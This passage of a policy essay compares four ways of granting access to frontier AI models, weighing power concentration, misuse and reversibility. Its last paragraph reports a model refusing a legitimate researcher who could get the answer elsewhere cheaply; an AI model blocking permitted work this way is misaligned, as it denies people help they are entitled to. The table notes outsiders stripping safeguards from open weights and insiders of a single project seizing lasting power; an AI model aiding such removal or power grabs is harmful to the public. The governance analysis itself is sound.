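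The calculation with n holders favours a monopoly less than it seems to. A single holder with a 1% yearly chance of abusing its power is ten times as dangerous as ten holders with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each. A monopolist also has more to gain from abusing its power, since nobody else could resist. Hadshar thinks such extreme concentration would be hard to reverse, so the catastrophe might also last.

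Publishing a model's weights and restricting the model to a small group may both be irreversible. A government can't recall published weights, and citizens may not be able to take power back from a group that no longer needs them. This favours arrangements that keep both options open while people find out how dangerous the models are. A regulator can let more people use a restricted model later, provided the people who already have it haven't become powerful enough to prevent it.

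### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of providing access to a frontier model. In the table, "broad paid access" means that several competing companies sell access to closed models, and "vetted access" means that some abilities are restricted but most remain available to any paying customer.

| Arrangement | Gatekeeping power | Shaping power | Exclusive capability | Misuse | Reversibility |
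|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Low for the model's developer, but chip and cloud suppliers keep theirs | Low, because users can retrain the model, though many keep the default | Low for published models, but labs can keep better ones | Highest by outsiders, who can remove safeguards | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Broad paid access | Moderate, because customers can switch sellers | Moderate to high, because a few sellers choose the defaults | Moderate, because sellers can keep better models | Moderate, because sellers can monitor users but not stop them all | Sellers can restrict or withdraw a model |
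| Vetted access for dangerous abilities | High for those abilities, moderate for the rest | Much the same as broad paid access | Shared among approved users, who gain a lead over everyone else | Lower, if vetting works and nobody steals the model | Regulators can widen access, and narrow it unless weights leak |
| Single controlled project | Highest | Highest | Highest | Lowest by outsiders, but potentially catastrophic by insiders | Possible on paper, but the project may refuse |

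Different arrangements can apply to different abilities of the same model, or to the same ability at different times. If defenders got a new hacking ability first, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, a lab could publish the weights once attackers could do little with them. AISI's results suggest that defenders may have only a few months before an open model catches up, so they would need access immediately. Knowledge about dangerous viruses might have to stay restricted for years, because protecting people from a disease takes longer than updating software.

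Vetting gives someone the power to refuse access, and it will sometimes block legitimate users. The researcher whom Opus 5.5 turned away could get an answer elsewhere for five cents. If every seller had to apply the same restriction, refused applicants would have no alternative, so they would need a quick appeal to someone who works for neither the lab nor the government that set the rule.
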